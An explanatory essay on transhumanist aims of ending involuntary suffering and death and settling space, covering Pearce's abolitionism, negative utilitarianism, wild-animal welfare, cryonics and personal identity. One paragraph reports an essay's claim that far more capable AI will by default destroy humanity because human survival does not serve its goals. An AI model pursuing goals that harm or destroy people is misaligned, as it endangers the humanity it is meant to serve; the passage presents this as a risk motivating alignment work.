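# Far futures without involuntary suffering or involuntary death: the visions, their ethics and the evidence

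## The three aims and where they came from

Transhumanism is a movement to use science and technology to lift limits that people have long taken as fixed. Its common statement of purpose is *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 2009), eight short articles based on a version that twenty-two people wrote in 1998. The first article expresses the hope of overcoming ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and "our confinement to planet Earth".

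Apart from its mention of cognitive shortcomings, the article comes close to three hopes that recur in writing about the far future: that nobody suffers against their will, that nobody dies against their will, and that civilisation spreads beyond Earth. The match is loose for death, because a person who never aged could still die in other ways, such as drowning. The Declaration addresses such deaths only in its eighth article, which defends each person's freedom to choose cryonics, the storage of a legally dead person at very low temperature in the hope of later revival.

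Suffering is involuntary when the sufferer has not chosen it and would not accept it on reflection. A runner's pain in the last miles of a marathon is voluntary, because she entered the race and would enter it again. A migraine the following week is involuntary. The test is harder to apply to a baby or a hen, which can reflect very little, and most cases are of this kind because the seventh article extends concern to "all sentience".

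### From the wording of 1998 to that of 2009

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, posted a draft titled *Transhumanist Principles 2.1* to a mailing list on 27 March 1998. According to its first article, humanity "will be radically changed by technology". The drafters foresaw "the feasibility of redesigning the human condition", including the inevitability of ageing, "unchosen psychology, suffering" and confinement to Earth.

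Bostrom added animals three days later, almost incidentally. A member of the list had objected that a movement that defends research cannot call itself politically neutral towards a party that would ban it. In his reply of 30 March, *Re: Transhumanist Principles 2.1*, Bostrom rewrote the article on politics to include the well-being of all sentience, and proposed the name "Declaration". The first article then stood for about a decade. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) still gives it in the wording of the draft.

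In January 2009 the World Transhumanist Association, by then renamed Humanity+, was electing a new board. *Humanity+ Board Elections Underway* (2009), a Fight Aging! blog post, listed a revision of the Declaration among the year's tasks. The present text, which the board adopted that March, is more cautious than the old one. Humanity "stands to be profoundly affected" rather than "will be radically changed", and the possibility of "broadening human potential" replaces the feasibility of redesign. A new third article states that some realistic scenarios lead to the loss of most or all of what people value.

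The other change is an adjective added to "suffering". The 1998 Declaration applied "unchosen" to psychology but left "suffering" unqualified. Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* (2005) has "unnecessary suffering", and the 2009 Declaration has "involuntary suffering". Neither version of the Declaration comes with a commentary explaining the change, but it affects what the aim commits anyone to. Whether suffering is necessary depends on what it is for, and a doctor or a government might claim to decide that on the sufferer's behalf. The word "involuntary" leaves the decision to the person who suffers, so the many mourners who would refuse a pill against grief could do so without conflicting with the aim.

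### Older sources of the three aims

People hoped for longer life long before the movement began. Bostrom begins his history with Gilgamesh, the Sumerian king who finds a herb of immortality and loses it to a snake. He also cites the Enlightenment philosopher Condorcet, who thought that the average human lifespan might grow without any fixed limit, but that man would not become immortal.

Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Russian librarian and philosopher, set humanity the "common task" of physically resurrecting all the dead through future science and technology (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov (1829—1903)*). Chepurin and Dubilet (2023), in *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons*, date his sprawling main work, which he left unpublished, to the 1870s through the 1890s. His argument was religious and relied on a distinction between two Russian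 words. According to Dobieszewski's study of his thought, *voskresenie* is the resurrection that God brings about for people, while *voskreshenie* is the raising of the dead that God accomplishes through people. Fedorov believed that Christianity required the second of mankind. A friend whose letter opens *What was man created for?* (1990), an English selection of Fedorov's works, did not share the plan but thought it "not as crazy as it sounds".

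In Fedorov's scheme, the reunited families would live in space. A caption from the Russian State Library on Google Arts & Culture describes them populating other planets and spreading "divine" life around the universe. Two of the three aims thus go back at least to Fedorov, but he did not treat them as optional. In the extracts reprinted in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Non-Mormons on Transfiguration and Resurrection*, each person is "a son of all the deceased fathers", and everyone has a duty to raise those fathers. This seems to leave no room for a dead person who would not want to be raised. The Declaration turned the duty into a personal choice.

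J. D. Bernal, a British physicist and Marxist, came to the idea of settling space on secular grounds. The enemies in the title of his *The World, The Flesh and The Devil* (1929) are the inorganic forces of nature, the human body, and the desires and confusions of the mind. SF Encyclopedia's *Bernal, J D* summarises his account of the conquest of space, in which stations and vast habitats give humanity a foothold in the solar system and solar sails drive its ships. Bernal wrote that as religion gave way to science, the paradise of the soul was fading before the Utopia of the species. He considered the future he described less a fulfilment of humanity than a transformation, the setting up of one or several new species. Olaf Stapledon acknowledged the book's influence in the preface to his novel *Star Maker* (1937).

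Fedorov's plan depends on a future science that can recover people from dust. Robert Ettinger, an American, asked what could be done for someone who dies this week. In *The Prospect of Immortality*, which he first put out in 1962 and Doubleday published in 1964, he argued that a body stored in liquid nitrogen will keep, because chemical activity all but stops, and that medicine will go on improving. He concluded that doctors should freeze the dying now and leave later doctors to repair both the damage from freezing and whatever caused the death. Benjamin Franklin had wished for something similar two centuries before, when he imagined being kept with a few friends in a cask of Madeira to see America a hundred years on, but he thought that he lived, in words that Bostrom quotes, "too near the infancy of science". Ettinger's argument assumes that the frozen brain still holds enough of the person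 for anyone to repair, which he could not establish.

Within the movement, the aim of ending suffering probably owes most to the British philosopher David Pearce. His manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) argued that biotechnology should abolish suffering in all sentient life. Pearce and Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, but the aim was less secure in the association than the first article now suggests. In *Transhumanism 2011* (2011), Pearce recalls doubting whether overcoming suffering was "really at the heart of a transhumanist agenda" before Bostrom persuaded him that it was.

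The aims do not depend on one another. Pearce's programme would work even if nobody ever left Earth and people still died at eighty, and Bernal's could go ahead without reducing misery.

### What such a future would contain

Manifestos contain little about daily life, but two essays from the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good, describe some of it. In *A future where everyone is okay*, nobody has dementia, cancer or any other disease, and nobody dies without consenting to it. Everyone has the resources of a billionaire. The writer would like to charter a rocket to Australia, a journey of a few hours, and to try living on a yacht for a few months. People overcome loneliness with the help of an unlimited supply of AI therapists and matchmakers who understand everyone.

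The material part of this vision is post-scarcity, a condition in which goods are so plentiful that nobody must work or compete to have enough. A drinking fountain in a park already works this way, because nobody has to earn the water and one person's drink leaves no less for the next. Post-scarcity would make food, housing, medicine and travel available on the same terms.

Richard Ngo's essay *Characterising utopia* catalogues improvements to individual lives, relationships and humanity as a whole. He points out that people who spend less time on necessities have more time to compete for status, and not everyone can come top. He also complains that transhumanists focus too much on the happiness, lifespan and intelligence of individuals, when most people who are asked what gives their lives meaning put other people first. He is more relaxed about pain than Pearce, and suggests that something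 like physical pain or frustration might stay, for variety, as long as the worst extremes go. He is undecided about some changes, including merging with other minds and giving oneself over to pure pleasure.

Even the more hopeful essay, *A future where everyone is okay*, accepts that some suffering will probably persist, because someone who keeps treating others badly may end up with no human friends. It is hard to say whether that suffering is voluntary, since the person chose the behaviour but not the loneliness.

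Ngo also writes that the more people there are with worthwhile lives, the better, and that space has room for uncountable trillions. This is the total view, which holds that an outcome is better the more well-being it contains in total, including the well-being of people who would otherwise never exist. Suppose a couple could have a third child, who would be happy and would not affect anyone else's happiness. On the total view, the world is better if they have the child. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only by being better or worse for particular people, and if the child never exists, there is nobody for whom that is worse. Curing the asthma of the daughter they already have is an improvement on either view. The case for filling the galaxy with new people therefore depends heavily on the total view, but people now alive can be worth saving from death even if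 that view is wrong.

Existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, threaten all of these hopes at once. The fifth article of the Declaration lists reducing these risks among the "urgent priorities", alongside relieving grave suffering. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, treats reducing them as only half of the work, since people can also try to improve the futures in which humanity survives.

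*A future where everyone is okay* treats AI as the main existential risk. The essay's cures and comforts come from machines far more capable than people, and it argues that such machines will by default destroy humanity because humanity's survival does not serve their goals. The vision therefore depends on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or humanity intend. In a harmless version of the problem, a driver trying to get home asks a navigation program for the shortest route, and it does what she typed but leads her onto a farm track at the edge of a river.

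### Can it be done, would it be good, is it likely?

Bernal began his essay by distinguishing "the future of desire and the future of fate," which he thought human reason had never learnt to separate. Writers on these aims still find it difficult. In *Transhumanist Declaration*, a message of 8 April 1998, Bostrom wrote that in conversation he defined transhumanism as the view that we "can and should" use technology to overcome our biological limits. He proposed, as an improvement, that technology will dramatically transform the human condition and that it is good to use rational methods to overcome those limits. The new definition keeps the claim about value but replaces the claim about feasibility with a forecast. *A future where everyone is okay* combines feasibility, value and forecast in its passage on health: cells can in principle replicate forever, an end to sickness would be good,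 and people "will" get there with AI systems that they are likely to build. Ngo does at least warn readers that he used the future tense for style and that they should take his descriptions as hopes, not predictions.

The claims need different kinds of evidence. Physics, laboratory work and naturally occurring human cases can show whether something is possible. Success counts for more than failure here, because one well-preserved brain shows that preservation of that quality is possible, while a ruined one shows only that the method failed that time. A calculation can show that known physics permits a journey to another star, but not that anyone will pay for it. Bostrom drew this distinction in *What is Transhumanism?* (1998), which describes space colonisation as feasible but prohibitively expensive.

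No experiment settles whether such a future would be good. Philosophers argue about it from principles, which they test on imagined cases, and people who already live with unusually little pain can report what they gain and what they miss. Surveys show what people want, which is some evidence of what is good for them but not proof. People can also agree on what a future would be like and disagree about whether it would be good. *Russian Thought Lecture 9 Nikolai Fedorov and the Utopia of the Resurrected* (2013) recalls that the Crystal Palace, the perfectly ordered society imagined by the Russian novelist Chernyshevsky, was a dystopia to the narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*. *The Man of the Future* (1929), an article in New Zealand's Taranaki Daily News that seems to be a response to Bernal, asked readers whether they wanted such a future more than "the old heaven and the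 old earth".

Likelihood is the hardest of the three to get evidence for. Trends, costs and expert forecasts all bear on it, but none of them reaches very far ahead. Bernal gave his scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance of occurring", and said that he had to justify the figure from causes already at work. He thought prediction was most reliable for the material world, where the first stages were almost a matter of mathematics, and least reliable for human desires, which decide what people will build once they are able to. He judged the psychology of his day to be hardly more advanced than physics had been in Aristotle's time.

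## Arguments about abolishing suffering

Pearce calls his plan to end suffering abolitionism, a name that recalls the campaign against slavery, which many people once thought natural or inevitable. After *The Hedonistic Imperative* he gave a shorter version of the case in two talks, which he published on his website as HedWeb's *The Abolitionist Project* (2007). The most compact statement is in a new edition of that text, in which Pearce (2026) reduces it to two premises and a conclusion:

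1. Suffering, meaning any unpleasant experience, does nothing for thought or motivation that a signal without the unpleasantness could not do.
2. The mechanisms that produce suffering are products of evolution, coded in DNA, and people can therefore edit them.
3. Ending suffering in all sentient life is therefore achievable, and it is a moral duty.

To establish a duty, the argument also needs a moral premise, because neither of the other two is about what anyone ought to do. This premise is that suffering is bad whoever undergoes it, and that those who can end it should. Pearce defends it in the HedWeb talk, starting from how urgent our own pain feels. A man who has just caught his hand in a door has no patience with a friend who reminds him of the finer things in life. Pearce argues that physics gives no person or moment a special status, so a stranger's agony deserves the same urgency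 as one's own.

The second premise is stronger as a claim about evolution than about gene editing. Pearce accepts that hundreds of gene variants with small effects influence mood, and that nobody can yet adjust so many at once in an embryo.

He looks to biology because he doubts that better living conditions alone can abolish suffering. Each person has a hedonic set-point, a partly inherited level of well-being to which mood tends to return after good or bad luck. If so, wealth or even eternal youth would leave most people about as content as they were. In *The End of Suffering* (2006), Power recalls that the philosopher John Stuart Mill, depressed in his early twenties, asked himself whether he would be happy if all his social reforms succeeded, and answered no.

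### Gradients of bliss

The simplest way to bypass the set-point is wireheading, which means stimulating the brain's reward system through implanted electrodes. Rats that can stimulate themselves this way by pressing a lever neglect to eat, drink or sleep, and keep pressing until they collapse. Pearce thinks the pleasure would not fade with use. But it would also be independent of the person's circumstances, so a wirehead in a burning house would feel no worse than before the fire. He adds that wireheads would not want to raise children, and that the prospect appeals only to a few severely depressed people.

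Pearce wants people to live instead on gradients of bliss, with moods that still rise and fall with events but never drop below neutral. Drugs might achieve this for a time, but he prefers to change the genes. In a conversation published in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness* (Raal, 2025), he suggests that if moods now run roughly from −10 to +10, engineered moods might run from +70 to +100. A cook at +95 who touched a hot stove might fall to +72 and pull her hand away, because the fall would carry the information that pain carries now. She could also still prefer Mozart to Beethoven while enjoying both far more.

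His models for such a life are hyperthymic people, who are nearly always very happy without being manic, but whose happiness still varies. He also cites Jo Cameron, a retired teacher who feels little pain or anxiety.

It is uncertain whether a smaller pleasure could serve the same function as pain. Bostrom told Power that he thought the project feasible in the long term, given enough wisdom. But people without pain would need some other system to make them withdraw a hand quickly from danger, and he considered psychological pain much harder to replace. Pearce points out that a robot can avoid corrosive acid without agony, which shows that avoiding harm does not require suffering. But the robot presumably feels nothing, so the example does not show that a creature with only pleasant feelings would leap back from a hot stove. Pearce also reports that genome-edited animals with raised set-points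 already live under observation and behave normally, but he names no laboratory or study.

Part of what makes a feeling unpleasant may be that the person urgently wants it to stop. If so, a dip strong enough to make the cook drop everything might still be unpleasant, wherever it falls on Pearce's scale. His fallback is to have implants or machines that feel nothing detect harm instead.

Bruce Charlton, who taught evolutionary psychiatry at Newcastle, put a different objection to Power: a society of perfectly happy people would probably lose out to a less happy but more driven one. Pearce answered that rats on Prozac stop deferring to higher-ranking rats, and that very happy people are hard to dominate. Charlton agreed that happy people are often driven, but he still expected a society that adjusted its citizens' moods for drive to defeat one that adjusted them for happiness. His objection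 concerns competition between groups, while the rats are evidence about rank within a group. If he is right, a world without suffering could fail to last even if it is possible and good.

### How the aim changes with the ethics

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, wrote that suffering makes a direct moral appeal for help, while there is no comparable demand to increase the happiness of a man who is doing well anyway. Negative utilitarianism extends this idea into a complete moral theory, in which the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering. Someone who holds it strictly would have no moral goal left once suffering had ended. Pearce, who calls himself a negative utilitarian, counts this in the theory's favour in BLTC Research's *The Pinprick Argument* (2005), because people could fully achieve its goal.

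Classical utilitarians give happiness and suffering equal weight, so even after suffering ended they would have to go on producing happiness without limit, perhaps by converting matter into "hedonium", a hypothetical substance organised only for bliss. Pearce suggested a compromise to Raal, in which a civilisation living on gradients of bliss would occupy a bubble surrounded by hedonium. A classical utilitarian would lose very little by accepting this compromise.

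Suffering-focused ethics is the wider family of views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, asks the reader to imagine passing a house in which someone is in torment and being able to help at no risk. Almost any other errand would seem trivial. The example strongly supports putting severe suffering first, but it does little to show that relieving boredom is urgent. Knutsson and Vinding (2024), in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, write that the main concern is usually severe suffering rather than discomfort. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), most such views also recognise that other things matter. People who hold these views need not give Pearce's programme high priority, and Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) includes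 an essay giving reasons not to.

How much priority suffering should have is hard to settle. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, the philosopher Toby Ord objects to each option, from strictest to mildest. He argues that someone who gives happiness no weight must be indifferent when a joyful utopia is reduced to a life of muzak and potatoes, and that someone who lets happiness break ties, but never outweigh any suffering, must make that same change to spare one inhabitant the prick of a rose thorn.

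A more moderate view is that no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering above some threshold. Ord asks its supporters to line up every degree of suffering from agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If no single step makes things infinitely worse, agony is only finitely many times as bad as a pinprick. Some amount of happiness outweighs a pinprick, and happiness can increase without limit, so some amount must outweigh the agony too. To keep the threshold, supporters have to accept that one of these barely distinguishable steps makes things infinitely worse. Ord finds that very unintuitive, but he can imagine someone accepting it.

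The mildest view is that suffering counts for more than happiness. Suppose it counts ten times as much, and a woman accepts 5 units of suffering at the gym for 10 units of happiness afterwards. Her life improves by 5 units. But on this view her happiness counts as only 1 unit against the 5 of suffering, so she has made the world worse and others ought to stop her. This is a serious problem for a movement that promises to leave voluntary hardship alone.

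Ord also wrote that no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* disputes this by naming several supporters, including J. W. N. Watkins, who called himself a "sort of negative utilitarian". Some sympathetic critics try to repair the theory. Fricke (2002), in *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus*, found no satisfactory way to give pain priority over pleasure, but thought two preference-based versions worth further study.

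Many people value autonomy, knowledge or achievement for their own sake, and can welcome less suffering only if these survive. Pearce replies that people living on gradients of well-being would keep their preferences and gain energy, so they should pursue their projects more effectively. An anonymous academic is only partly persuaded. Their critique, *Objections to bioethical abolitionism from a non-hedonistic perspective*, which Pearce hosts on his site, proposes an "abolitionism light" that would end unbearable suffering and despair but leave people whatever sensitivity to pain they need to look after themselves. This would require far less of the technology, and it does not depend on the claim that pleasure can replace pain entirely.

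### The world-destruction argument

In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and a negative utilitarian ruler would have a duty to use it. Smart thought using it would be plainly wicked. Classical utilitarians can object that the weapon would also destroy happiness, but strict negative utilitarians give that happiness no weight.

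Smart was criticizing remarks by Popper, but Popper was not committed to the conclusion. According to Ord, he replied that he had meant reducing suffering as one of three rules of thumb for public policy, along with tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny.

Pearce accepts more of it. He told Raal that he would press a hypothetical off-switch for all suffering, although he wants the law to uphold the sanctity of life. In *The Pinprick Argument*, he argues that nobody could plan the end of all life painlessly, because even contemplating it would cause distress, and that the plan would fail anyway. These are good practical reasons for a negative utilitarian not to try, but they do not answer Smart, because his imagined weapon could go off before anyone had heard of it.

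In a draft later published in *Inquiry*, Simon Knutsson (2017) argues that traditional utilitarians, who add up happiness and subtract suffering, face a parallel problem. If ten billion people lived in a paradise without suffering, each with a well-being of +90, someone could kill them all painlessly and replace them with ten billion others at +91. The total would rise by ten billion, so a traditional utilitarian must call the killing right.

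Utilitarians usually give three answers to cases like this. They can say that the killing would be less objectionable than it sounds, that it would almost never have the best results in practice, or that good people should develop characters that rule it out. Knutsson finds that none of these answers works better for traditional utilitarianism than for negative utilitarianism. A negative utilitarian can note, for instance, that killing all humans would leave wild animals to suffer with nobody to help them. Knutsson also judges it less objectionable to kill in order to prevent suffering, as a vet does with a badly injured animal, than to kill in order to make room for happier beings.

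If Knutsson is right, the possibility of world destruction is no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism, though it may be a reason to reject both. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill the innocent, whatever the effect on total happiness or suffering, can reject them consistently. Another response is to change the theory of value. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) replaces pleasure and pain with needs, which is meant to avoid a duty to end all sentient life.

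Abolitionism is defensible either way, because one can want to end suffering for the sake of the people and animals who would go on living without it.

### What the word "involuntary" adds

Pearce states his aim in two ways. In answer to critics, he writes that he wants to eliminate "involuntary agony", and that challenge, effort and voluntary hardship may stay. But in the same text he defines suffering as any unpleasant experience, and he told Raal that the goal is "outright abolition of all experience below hedonic zero". The anonymous critic suspects that the word "involuntary" is mainly tactical and quotes Pearce's remark that even a hint of compulsion distresses most people and so sabotages the project.

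A woman might want to run a marathon and feel it hurt. If her parents had edited her genes so that her mood could never fall below +70, the race could still be hard enough to make her legs give way, but she could not suffer from it. If she relied on drugs instead, she could stop taking them before the race. The narrower aim of abolishing only involuntary suffering therefore fits a reversible treatment much better than an inherited one, although Pearce considers drugs only a stopgap.

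Children and future people cannot consent to such editing. Pearce replies that parents already choose a child's language and religion without consent, and that the objection would also rule out correcting inherited diseases. So a lack of consent cannot be decisive by itself. But people accept the correction of a disease because almost any adult would later be glad of it, and it is harder to say the same of losing every unpleasant feeling. Asking the edited children when they grow up would not settle the question, because the editing would have shaped their judgment. Genes also shape the judgment of unedited people who say they would not give up their sadness.

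In his conversation with Raal, Pearce tests that last attitude by imagining an alien civilisation that has lived for generations on gradients of bliss. He asks whether anyone would urge the aliens to bring suffering back, and thinks hardly anyone would. If so, much of the resistance to abolition may be attachment to whatever already exists. The two choices differ in that advising the aliens to suffer means proposing to harm others, unlike declining to change oneself.

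Animals cannot consent to anything so complicated, and Pearce compares them to toddlers, who need looking after. The political scientist Charles Rubin, quoted in the critique, put humans in the animals' position. He imagined a fleet arriving from space to rebuild human psychology and the Earth's ecology for our own good, and thought that people would be alarmed. Pearce admits that his ideas are paternalistic, and has written that superintelligent visitors might see humans much as humans see toddlers or pets.

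### Brave New World, character and grief

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, citizens take a drug called soma whenever they feel gloomy, and their lives are shallow. Many people think Pearce's world would be like this. Pearce replies that Huxley's state also suppresses autonomy, serious thought and real relationships, and that ending agony requires none of this. The reply works against the claim that a happy society must be like Huxley's. It is less effective against the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, who fears that rulers could use the technology to pacify their subjects. According to the critique, an authoritarian government could allow drugs that make people docile and ban those that raise self-esteem. Even if happiness didn't make people obedient, they might care less about being free if their well-being no longer depended on circumstances, because oppression would no longer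 hurt them.

Another common objection is that suffering builds character. Pearce answers that people who grow after a trauma do so despite it, and that those who suffer greatly are on average no wiser or kinder than others, but he cites no study for this. In the earlier talk, he also said that prolonged low mood leads to helplessness and despair, while higher mood strengthens motivation.

Compassion is a harder case, since someone who had never felt pain might not understand why it matters. The psychologist Joe Forgas, whom the critique cites, found that happy people rely more on their own thoughts and pay less attention to the outside world. Pearce would respond by engineering greater empathy as well. A shortage of compassion might do little damage in a world where nobody suffered, but it could do a great deal during the transition, because happy people would have to finish abolishing suffering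 for everyone else, including animals. Pearce predicted in *The Pinprick Argument* that minds in perfect psychological health might be unable to take negative utilitarianism seriously.

Some people think that happiness requires contrast. Pearce pointed out to Raal that people with lifelong depression suffer without any happiness to compare it with, and that a hedonic range from +70 to +100 would leave plenty of contrast. This seems a sufficient answer. Pearce also argues that depression takes meaning out of life, and that the more pleasurable an experience is, the more meaningful it seems. But an experience can seem meaningful without being so, as when a man is delighted with a life he has wasted. Anyone who thinks that meaning depends on what a person does will also want to know how happy people would spend their time.

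Grief raises the issue most sharply, because many people regard it as the fitting response to a death. A widower who felt nothing would seem not to have loved his wife. Pearce's general principle is that engineers could keep the functions of painful emotions without what he calls their "nasty raw feels". A widower engineered in this way would know what he had lost, would far rather have his wife back, and might stop work for a month and think of little else. But his mood would fall only from +95 to +72, so he would still feel better at her funeral than anyone alive today feels at a wedding. Some people would count this as grief in everything that matters. Others hold that the pain is itself the recognition of how much she was worth, and they would say that a man who felt so good had not taken in her death.

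Grief is a particular problem for negative utilitarians. Smart argued that, on their view, a painless death benefits the person who dies, so mourning out of sympathy for the victim would be irrational. A mourner can reject that and still support the narrower version of abolitionism, which leaves chosen grief alone, unlike the version that ends every feeling below neutral.

### Wild animals and predators

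Pearce extends the project to all sentient beings, most of which are not human. He expects meat grown from cells to replace meat from slaughtered animals once it is cheaper and tastier. Wild animals are a much larger problem. Enormous numbers of them starve, fall ill or are killed by predators, and this suffering does not come from an industry that people could close.

The argument that wild animals fare badly on the whole owes much to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng and the philosopher Oscar Horta, whom Knutsson cites. Many species have large numbers of offspring, most of which die young. If a pair of fish produces a thousand young and the population stays level, on average only two live to replace their parents. Whether the short lives of the rest contain more suffering than pleasure depends on how quickly they die and how much a newly hatched fish can feel. Estimates of that balance are uncertain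 even for animals that people keep and can watch. Knutsson reports that when two specialists rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10, one gave chickens raised for meat a 3 and the other gave them a −8.

Pearce's least radical proposal is to care for elephants by guarding calves against predators, treating injuries and disease, and using contraception to prevent overpopulation. He estimates that this would cost two to three billion dollars a year for all 500,000 African elephants, though according to the critique he gives no source for the figure. For predators, he suggests more drastic measures: letting them die out through contraception, fitting them with electrodes that reward peaceful behaviour, or editing their genes so that they no longer hunt. Their former prey could then lose their fear.

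Pearce also proposes gene drives, genetic alterations that pass to far more than the usual half of an animal's offspring and so spread through a wild population. They could limit fertility in fast-breeding species, so that fewer animals are born only to die young.

The most obvious objection is ecological risk. If wolves stopped killing deer, the deer would multiply until they ran out of food and starved, which is hardly kinder than being killed by a wolf. Pearce proposes controlling the deer's fertility as well. That would prevent overpopulation, but it would make people responsible for the numbers of every species whose predators they had changed, for as long as the arrangement lasted. According to the critique, nobody knows how such changes would affect the food web, and people who value species for their own sake would lose the predators altogether or keep them only as plant-eaters.

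Pearce has become more cautious. In 2007 he expected that computing power and tiny robots would eventually make redesigning whole ecosystems technically trivial. He now describes a project that would take about a century and require ecological models and forms of government that do not yet exist, and he wants tests in contained environments before any release. This position answers the charge of recklessness better than his 2007 text did, but it also means that the wild-animal part of the programme is, for now, a research proposal.

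He has never expected people to sacrifice much to abolish suffering. In the HedWeb talk he observed that most shoppers who eat eggs will choose free-range ones if they cost a penny more than battery eggs, but that sales fall sharply if they cost twenty pence more. He hoped that technology would eventually make kindness to wild animals cost as little as that extra penny. He estimates the cost for the elephants at 4,000 to 6,000 dollars per animal each year.

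## Arguments about preserving every person

Everyone could still die in a world without suffering, as long as the deaths were painless. People who want to preserve everyone therefore need a separate reason to think that death is bad for the person who dies. The Greek philosopher Epicurus thought there was no such reason, because a person's death has not happened while she is alive, and once it has happened she no longer exists for it to be bad for her.

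### Why death might be bad for the one who dies

The usual reply is the deprivation account, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel defended in 1970. It holds that death is bad for someone to the extent that it deprives her of good life she would otherwise have had. If a falling branch kills a woman of thirty who would have had fifty more good years, she never feels the loss, but her life has gone much worse than if the branch had missed. An Epicurean can still ask at what moment she is worse off. Defenders can answer that they are comparing two whole lives, and that the comparison does not require such a moment.

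The account does not imply that every death is bad, so it suits an aim that covers only involuntary death. On this account, a patient whose last weeks would contain only agony loses nothing by dying sooner. Story (2024), in *Cryonics*, mentions two rival accounts, one on which annihilation is bad in itself, apart from any lost years, and another on which death is bad because it frustrates the desires that give a person reason to go on living, such as wanting to see a child grow up. He notes that all the major views allow that staying alive can be worse than death.

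On the deprivation account, how much a person loses by dying depends on what else could have happened. A ninety-year-old man who dies of pneumonia may lose only a year or two. But if doctors could have preserved him, and later doctors could have revived him for several good centuries, burying him deprives him of those centuries.

### When a person is beyond saving

A stopped heart counted as death until doctors learned to restart it. The usual definitions now require that the heart or brain has stopped irreversibly, but in practice a doctor can judge only whether present methods could reverse the damage. In 1992 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed a definition that does not depend on the state of medicine, called information-theoretic death. According to this definition, as quoted in *The Ethics of Exponential Life Extension through Brain Preservation* (Cerullo, 2016), a person is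 dead when the brain structures that encode memory and personality are so disrupted that nobody could recover them even in principle. By the same standard, a torn letter is not lost if all the pieces survive and someone could put them back together.

By this standard, a patient whose heart stopped an hour ago may be legally dead but still savable. Cremation would destroy the information in her brain at once and burial would destroy it more slowly, while good preservation would keep her savable for as long as the storage lasted. Nobody can tell by looking at her whether she is still savable, because that depends on how the brain stores memories and on what future technology could infer from damaged tissue.

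The definition is a better test of whether someone is lost than of whether she is alive. A preserved brain does nothing and feels nothing, and one can accept that its owner is recoverable without accepting that she is alive now. Supporters of cryonics need to show only that she is recoverable. That requires preservation to keep enough of the information, which has to be tested in the laboratory.

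### Whether the revived person would be the same

Revival benefits the person who died only if she is the one who wakes up. On a bodily view, a person is a living organism, or at least its brain. If doctors thawed and repaired her own brain, she would survive, much as a patient survives surgery, though this becomes less clear the more tissue they had to replace. A whole-brain emulation, a detailed model of her brain running on a computer, would contain none of her body, so on this view she would still be dead even if it had all her memories.

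On a psychological view, a person remains the same person over time if her memories, character and plans are continuous, provided that the later ones come from the earlier ones in the right way. An accurate emulation could then be the same person, but a repaired brain that had lost all its memories could not. Minerva and Sandberg (2017), in *Euthanasia and Cryothanasia*, accept that someone revived with total amnesia would be a new person, but think some people would still prefer this to an ordinary death. On the psychological view, it is hard to see what the dead person would gain from it beyond the satisfaction of knowing that someone like her might live.

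Cerullo argues that the connectome, the complete pattern of connections between a brain's neurons, contains all the information that matters for identity. He points to patients who recovered after their brains became electrically silent in extreme cold. These cases are good evidence that identity does not require unbroken brain activity. They provide little evidence about whether an emulation would preserve identity, because the patients kept their own brains, including the molecular detail that a map of connections leaves out.

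A technician could also start two emulations from the same scan. Each would remember the dead woman's childhood and claim to be her, but they cannot both be identical to her, because they are two people. One response is that she survives only if there is exactly one copy, but then switching on a second machine in another city would kill her. On a branching view, a life can divide, and both copies continue it. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that people who hope to survive should care about psychological continuity rather than identity, and she has that continuity with each copy. Either of the last two views makes emulation an acceptable form of revival, but both require people to give up the ordinary assumption that only one future person could be them.

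The disagreement affects which kind of preservation to buy. In *Cryonics Chances*, Hanson favours chemical fixation, which locks a brain's proteins in place so that the brain can be stored much closer to room temperature. He concedes that this makes the biology harder to restart, but he expects emulation to be the first workable method of revival. Someone who holds the bodily view should be much less willing to accept that drawback.

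### The individual's wager

Ettinger argued that the freezer is more attractive than the grave because frozen people will at worst stay dead and at best enjoy a long future. Story calls this the standard argument for cryonics. The argument leaves out the price of cryonics, but a more careful version compares that price with the chance of success.

For illustration, suppose that a woman makes these guesses, which are invented:

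- The chance that her brain is well preserved is 40 per cent.
- If it is, the chance that storage lasts long enough is 50 per cent.
- If storage lasts, the chance that revival technology works is 30 per cent.
- If the technology works, the chance that somebody chooses to revive her is 50 per cent.

Multiplying the four guesses gives 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3 per cent. *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* explains that each guess has to assume the earlier steps have succeeded. The collapse of society would probably also bankrupt her cryonics provider, so treating the two risks as independent would give the wrong total.

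If preservation costs $56,000 in all, she should buy it if she values revival at more than $56,000 ÷ 0.03, or about $1.9 million. If she halves all four guesses, her chance of revival falls to about 0.19 per cent and the break-even value rises to about $30 million.

Robin Hanson's own figures, in *We Don't Have To Die* (2021), are more favourable. He took a price of $28,000 from the second most popular provider and advised doubling it to cover all expenses. He valued a revived life at $7 million, which he called standard, so preservation was worth buying if it had a 0.8 per cent chance of working. He put the chance at 5 per cent or more. He thought there was well under a 50 per cent chance that civilisation would collapse, that frozen brains would hold too little information, that the customer would die in a way that prevented freezing, or that future people would be unwilling to revive her.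 He thought the greatest danger was that the organisation storing her would fail, as one already had.

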